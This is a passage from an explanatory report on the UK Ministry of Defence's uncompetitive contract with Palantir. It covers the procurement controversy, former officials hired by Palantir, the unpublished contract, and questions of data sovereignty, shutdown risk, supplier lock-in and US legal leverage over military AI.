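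These denials cover the award and the procurement process, but they do not establish what Starmer, Mandelson and Karp discussed ten months earlier. The former minister Julian Smith told Pollard that the run-up to the decision was the real issue. There is no public evidence that the three men discussed the contract, but without a record of the meeting, the government cannot easily show that they did not.

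Pollard said on 24 February, in a written answer on Parallel Parliament, that the approvals required for Healey's decision had included those of the Treasury, the Cabinet Office and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In another answer that day, about budgets, he said the agreement had needed no separate Treasury approval. Both answers could be true if the Treasury took part in a wider review, but he did not explain the difference.

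### Officials who joined Palantir

Palantir hired four former ministry employees before the new agreement, according to an openDemocracy investigation reported by the technology news site DIGIT. The best known is Barnaby Kistruck, the ministry's former director of industrial strategy. He left in August 2025 and joined Palantir nine days later, as Amin and Geoghegan report in *Revealed* (2026).

openDemocracy understands that Kistruck played a key role in writing the Strategic Defence Review and the Defence Industrial Strategy. Its article, which appears as Progressive International's *The great Ministry of Defence to Palantir pipeline* (2026), does not suggest that he did anything wrong. The ministry barred him from using government information to give Palantir an unfair advantage, and from advising on bids for government contracts for 12 months after he left. The second restriction covered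 the whole period in which the ministry awarded and signed the new agreement.

Pollard told MPs that people who leave defence for any contractor have continuing obligations, and he praised Palantir for employing veterans. The ministry said in its notices that it had carried out a conflicts assessment. It has not published the assessment, and the law does not require it to.

### Palantir's review of software buying

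In September 2025 the ministry asked Palantir and five other members of its Defence Industrial Joint Council, a forum for officials and large suppliers, how it could buy software faster. Amin and Geoghegan obtained the council's records under freedom of information law and found that Palantir had led the work. Louis Mosley, the head of Palantir in Britain, presented a 23-page report to Pollard and senior procurement officials in February 2026.

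The report made 35 recommendations. It said there was "too much paperwork", proposed letting less senior officials approve deals and argued that the ministry should be able to expand "proven contracts without new competitions". By May the ministry had rejected only one recommendation outright, and an internal briefing recorded "significant progress" on the others. According to the minutes, Mosley welcomed how the ministry had received the work.

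The 2025 defence review had also found the ministry's buying too slow. Palantir's report cannot have determined the December award, because Mosley presented the report two months later. The report could matter more in 2029, when Palantir would benefit from a rule that lets the ministry expand existing contracts without competition. Sue Hawley of the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption accepted that buying should be faster, but said the ministry should have asked independent experts rather than potential suppliers.

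### The unpublished contract

According to the government's *Guidance* on contract details notices (2025), public bodies must publish most contracts worth more than £5 million within 90 days, counting from the day they enter into them, although they may redact parts. The ministry signed on 30 December 2025, so its deadline was 29 March 2026.

The ministry missed the deadline. It had offered in its January notice to provide a redacted copy "upon request" after 90 days, "in line with the Procurement Act 2023". The Act has no such provision, as Amin pointed out. When he asked about the contract, an official told him the ministry had no particular reason for withholding it and blamed an "admin error". In early November the ministry promised to publish a redacted copy "imminently", but had not done so by 12 November 2026.

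Late publication is common. Transparency International found that three in ten contracts signed under the Act were still unpublished, according to Amin. The delay here has kept the public from checking what the higher price buys and whether the ministry negotiated a workable exit. A redacted copy might not answer either question, because the ministry omitted all the schedules, including the exit plan, when it published the 2022 contract.

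## Can Britain control military AI that it buys from US firms?

Control of military AI requires more than "sovereign" defence data, which ministers usually cite when asked this question. The ministry could own every file in a system and still be unable to run it without the supplier. Even if the contract forbade the supplier to switch the software off, the ministry might have no other firm ready to take over. The supplier's promises also would not bind the US government.

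### Who controls the data?

Ministers have given their firmest assurances about data. In a January 2026 written answer on Parallel Parliament, Pollard said that the ministry owns all the data used and developed in Palantir's software and controls the system the software runs on. He later told MPs that the data stays in the United Kingdom.

Palantir gives a similar account. In July 2025, Mosley told MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the ministry licenses Palantir's tools but owns its own data and the code it writes to process that data. He said that for data classified Secret or above, the software runs on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks. This is a stronger safeguard than a contract, because Palantir's staff abroad cannot reach the data remotely. He did not claim the same protection for data with lower classifications.

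Some Palantir employees see defence data. The company places engineers with its customers, and Pollard said in a written answer in May 2026 that those at the ministry can access only the data they need for specific tasks. The ministry also wants other contractors to use its data, and UK Defence Journal quotes Pollard as saying that it will be available to "the broader supply chain". "Sovereign" therefore means that the ministry decides who sees the data, which may include outsiders. When the Liberal Democrat spokesman Calum Miller asked for a guarantee that Palantir's data would not go beyond the ministry, Pollard instead talked about control of the data and its location.

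In a debate published on Parallel Parliament, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Fox argued that Palantir would hold the expertise in using the data for AI. He said that a sovereign capability means "not just owning the data but knowing how to use it". Lord Coaker repeated the assurances about data in reply, but did not address the point about expertise.

### Could Palantir shut the system down?

In February 2026 the ministry answered a written question on whether Palantir could shut down its system without the government's consent. In the answer, published on Parallel Parliament, Pollard said Palantir "cannot unilaterally shut down the MOD's use of the system", or alter the ministry's access to its data, without explicit consent. He based this on "contractual arrangements", including controls over the underlying data systems.

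Pollard's assurance about Palantir's legal rights is clear, but he did not say whether the company could technically stop the software, or what the ministry could do if Palantir broke the contract. A court might award damages months later, which would do little to help a headquarters planning an operation that week.

A gradual failure seems more likely than a sudden one. The software would keep running, but Palantir would stop fixing security flaws and sending updates. Pollard mentioned neither updates nor support, although the ministry had justified the direct award partly by saying that only Palantir could fully support its software. An air gap should make a remote shutdown difficult, but the software would still need updates.

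Pollard's answer also covers only a decision by Palantir itself. It does not cover what would happen if the US government ordered the company to stop, or if the agreement ended in March 2029 without a successor. When an MP asked about contingency plans for the end of Palantir's contracts, Pollard said that the ministry manages risk throughout a contract but does not comment on hypothetical scenarios. The ministry may have good security reasons for keeping such a plan secret, but Parliament cannot tell whether one exists. The contract might help answer that, but it was still unpublished in mid-November.

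### Could another supplier take over?

Mosley told the science committee that there is "no technical lock-in". Palantir keeps data in open formats and code in open-source languages such as Python, so a customer can move both to another platform. The committee's chair, the Labour MP and engineer Chi Onwurah, asked what a customer could take away. Mosley answered that the customer owns the data and the logic but would need "some substitute for the connections".

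For a model of the fleet, the ministry could take the records of ships, crews and spare parts, along with its own code for calculating the effect of a delayed repair. It would then have to rebuild the links to each source database and find new software to run everything.

Mosley's position that moving to another supplier is easy is hard to reconcile with the ministry's case for avoiding a competition, which is sound only if the ministry depends on Palantir. The ministry is probably closer to the truth, because open file formats do not remove the cost of new connections, security approval and retraining. Mosley accepted that a very useful service arguably creates a form of dependency, and thought customers should manage it through their contracts.

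There is little evidence from past exits. Mosley cited a Cabinet Office system that tracked goods crossing the border after Brexit. He said officials exported their data and logic when the contract ended, and that as far as he knew this went "seamlessly". The Liberal Democrat MP Martin Wrigley, who has designed IT systems for 40 years, had heard that the system ended up unused and that Palantir resisted its decommissioning. Both accounts appear to be second-hand. Mosley also said the border problem had become less pressing, so the system was easier to give up than software that commanders use every day would be.

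Wrigley also asked what Palantir's AI learns from a customer's combined data and who shares in the result. Mosley said the same access controls apply to analysed data as to the original records. He had said customers own their code, but he did not separately address who owns trained models. The ministry would need the models as well as the code, since retraining a model can take more work than rewriting the code around it.

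Wrigley and the Labour MP Lauren Sullivan asked Pollard for an exit strategy in the February debate. He said the ministry took lock-in "very seriously" and described its help for small British AI firms, but did not set out an exit strategy. John Glen, a Conservative, told him that viable alternatives would require more than a policy for small firms.

Ministers have not named an alternative to Palantir. In a Lords debate on 29 June 2026, a minister said officials had told him that Palantir was "the only available platform" for what defence needed. He said the ministry was looking for other companies with the same capability so that it could hold a competition next time. The Conservative peer Baroness Goldie had said in February that British companies were understood to be interested in the contract, but she did not identify them. Both statements could be right, because a British firm may have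 comparable software but no version ready for Secret military networks.

The NHS's plan to replace Palantir gives a rough idea of how long the ministry might need to change supplier. The newsletter writer EuropeanPowell (2026) reports in *One end date is not an exit* that in November 2026 the government said it would start procuring a replacement for Palantir's NHS data platform but keep the company until March 2029. Palantir's defence agreement ends in the same month, so if the NHS needs more than two years to switch, the ministry has little time left to arrange its own replacement. The campaign group Foxglove says the NHS contract obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of bridging support after termination. A similar clause would make it much safer for the ministry to leave, but ministers have not said whether they have one.

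### What could Washington do?

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when the data is stored abroad. The campaign group Open Rights Group lists it among the risks to Britain in *Tech Giants and Giant Slayers*. The legal test is whether the company controls the data, so storing it in Britain does not fully protect it. Microsoft told the French parliament that it could not guarantee data sovereignty for customers in France against a US demand, according to GovNet's *Why the UK Public Sector Must Put Sovereignty at the Heart*.

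In June the Lords minister stressed that the government's contracts are with Palantir UK. Using a British subsidiary may complicate an American demand for data, but would not necessarily block it if the parent company can obtain the data. The air gap offers better protection, because Palantir cannot hand over data that it does not hold and cannot reach. Forced disclosure is therefore less of a concern for Secret defence data than for NHS data, which is stored in Amazon's public cloud in London.

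The US government could also restrict what American firms supply, for example through the entity list, which names foreign organisations that companies need a licence to supply with certain US technology. The United States has given no public sign that it plans to use such powers against British defence. The danger would be greatest in a serious dispute between the two governments, which is also when Britain would most need to act alone. Miller pointed to Donald Trump's threat to annex the territory of a NATO ally, and the Labour MP Clive Lewis said that after Greenland Britain should "pivot away" from companies close to the president. Pollard answered that a close security relationship with the United States was in the national interest.

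The government has published little evidence of preparation. Kanishka Narayan, then a technology minister, said in March 2026 that the technology secretary had held no specific discussions with Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Palantir about the CLOUD Act or entity-list controls, according to Parallel Parliament's *Digital Service Providers* (2026). In November Lewis asked the Foreign Office about reports that Palantir had lost or been excluded from contracts in France and Switzerland and with the German army. The department replied that it had no Palantir contracts and had therefore made no exit assessment. The Ministry of Defence may have made its own preparations in private.

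American policy can also affect a supplier's own suppliers. After the US government designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk, the ministry was asked what assurances Palantir had given. Lord Coaker said in April that the ministry was satisfied with them, but he did not describe them. If Palantir had to drop a model because of a dispute in Washington, a British team using that model would have to test and approve a substitute.

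### The case for buying American

Pollard's case rests on speed and quality. Palantir's software already works, and he told MPs that the 2022 agreement reflected such technology's effect on operations, including in Ukraine. A new British system would have no comparable record, and the forces would have to wait for it while adversaries used AI. One peer said in June that Palantir had "rapidly and dramatically improved" the ministry's logistics and planning systems, though she gave no figures.

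Compatibility with allies, which the ministry cited in its direct award, adds to the case for buying. The US military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System, and a shared platform makes it easier for British and American planners to work from the same information. If Britain had a separate platform, the ministry would have to pay to develop it, connect it to allied systems, and maintain the platform and those connections. It would also need engineers whom it already struggles to recruit.

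Britain's F-35 aircraft depend on an American-led programme for upgrades and spare parts, so replacing Palantir would remove only a small part of the country's dependence on the United States. This is a good reason not to expect full independence, but a weaker reason to add to the dependence. Britain also has a stake in the F-35 programme because British companies make parts for every aircraft, whereas a software licence gives it no similar stake.

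Palantir adds that much of its expertise is already in Britain. Mosley said the company employs a quarter of its global workforce there and many former employees have founded British companies. Local engineers could help keep a system running during a short dispute, if their employer allowed it.

Support for buying American crosses party lines. James Cartlidge, the Conservative who forced the February debate, saw "huge mutual gain" in defence ties with the United States and accepted that many contracts rightly go to a single supplier, but he objected to the lack of competition and openness. In *The balancing act of delivering world-leading digital public services*, Heather Cover-Kus of techUK, a technology industry body, argues that government must balance sovereignty with security and capability. The House of Lords Library also records the view that complete digital sovereignty is unrealistic.

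### The case for British capability

In June 2026, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee made the fullest case against relying on Palantir. In *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026), it called the company's growing presence in the public sector an "unacceptable point of weakness" and the most worrying example of reliance on a few large suppliers. It argued that such reliance could leave public services at the mercy of foreign actors, and that other companies could provide the "middleware" that connects an organisation's data. The committee wrote in the report itself, *Rewiring the state* (2026), that the government seemed "worryingly comfortable" with its dependence.

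Onwurah (2026), in *The government's overreliance on firms like Palantir is undermining its vision*, added that dependence weakens the government's bargaining position on price, stifles competition and creates a single point of failure for attackers to exploit. Her point about price is the most relevant to defence, because the ministry had no rival bids to compare with the cost of the second agreement.

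The experience that British firms lose is harder to measure. Palantir's potential British rivals miss the chance its engineers get to learn how defence data works, and they gain no military customer to show to the next buyer. Cartlidge said British defence companies were already struggling for orders from their own government. Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, made a similar point about the American technology deals of 2025. In remarks reproduced by Tech Monitor, she warned against accepting investment today in exchange for "technological lock-in tomorrow".

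Some opponents would still object to Palantir's contract even if the company met every test of sovereignty. Amnesty International UK, for example, wants the government to remove Palantir from the Ministry of Defence because of the company's work for the Israeli military.

The committee's main recommendation was that ministers use the 2027 break clause in the NHS contract and find an in-house or British replacement. On defence, it asked the government to explain why it had awarded the defence contract without competition, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*. The committee also asked for a definition of technology sovereignty, a strategy to end lock-in and contingency plans for a CLOUD Act demand. Most of its reasoning also applies to defence, but its concerns about data access apply less where the ministry uses air-gapped networks.

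In October the government agreed to write a strategy on lock-in, with stronger internal skills and more open standards, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). It did not promise to use the NHS break clause or rule it out, and the following month it decided not to use it. The title of Lubrano's *Burnham wants digital sovereignty in London, but is courting Palantir* (2026) suggests that the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants both digital sovereignty and good relations with Palantir.

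### Palantir or dependence in general?

Bill McCluggage, a former director of IT strategy in the Cabinet Office, argues in *Forget Palantir, Microsoft is the government's real tech problem* that MPs are focusing on the wrong company. He says the government depends more on the Microsoft software on every civil servant's desktop than on Palantir. The committee also named Microsoft and AWS. Computer Weekly reports that AWS was the only bidder for a ten-year, £472 million contract with the tax authority in March 2026, so holding a competition does not guarantee a choice of supplier.

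The ministry has plans for American frontier models. If it used one through the supplier's servers, the supplier could withdraw it at once, although a modular design would make the model easier to replace than Palantir's software. On an air-gapped network, Palantir's software should be hard to switch off from abroad, but it is hard to replace.

Dependence on American firms is therefore a general problem, and Palantir is an unusually difficult case because its software connects so many other systems. Replacing Palantir with a British firm would not remove the dependence if the new product ran on an American cloud. It could also lock the ministry into a new supplier. Tech Policy Press' *The path to a sovereign tech stack* warns that domestic providers may tie governments to niche, proprietary products that cost more and do less.

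### Middle courses

Hosting American software in Britain is the easiest step, and the ministry has largely taken it. It helps most when the ministry also runs the machines and controls access to them. A British data centre run by an American company gives much less protection against a US order.

Open architecture would more directly help the ministry replace a supplier. Chatham House argues that open standards, interfaces and code reduce lock-in and the cost of later changes. The ministry has shown with SAPIENT that it can own an interface and let suppliers compete to provide the systems that use it. To do the same for its data platform, it would need to own the definitions of objects such as ships and units, and the specifications for every connection. It could require this ownership in the next contract, even if Palantir won it. But open interfaces will achieve little unless another company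 is ready to use them.

The ministry could give that company an opportunity by paying for a second supplier. Pollard has said that individual delivery teams decide where to use Palantir, so a rival could start with one team's work and build a record before 2029. To have a credible alternative, the ministry would have to pay for two similar products for a time. This would be easiest to justify for new projects, where nobody has to move existing data.

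Open-weight models, which users can download and run on their own machines, would give the ministry more control over the model itself. Neither the developer nor a foreign government could remotely switch off the ministry's copy. The ministry would still need computing power and skilled staff, and would have to replace the model as better ones appeared. It would also need software to connect the model to its data, which is Palantir's main role.

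Britain could share the cost of building that software with European allies. ITPro's *Digital rights organizers warn UK is too reliant on big tech* lists alternatives that campaigners mention, such as the French model developer Mistral, Germany's Centre for Digital Sovereignty and the Gaia-X cloud project, but none is ready to replace a military data platform. The countries sharing a European system would also have to agree on who could change it and who could export it. Britain would need its own copy of the code and the right to modify it, or it would replace some of its dependence on the US with dependence on France or Germany.
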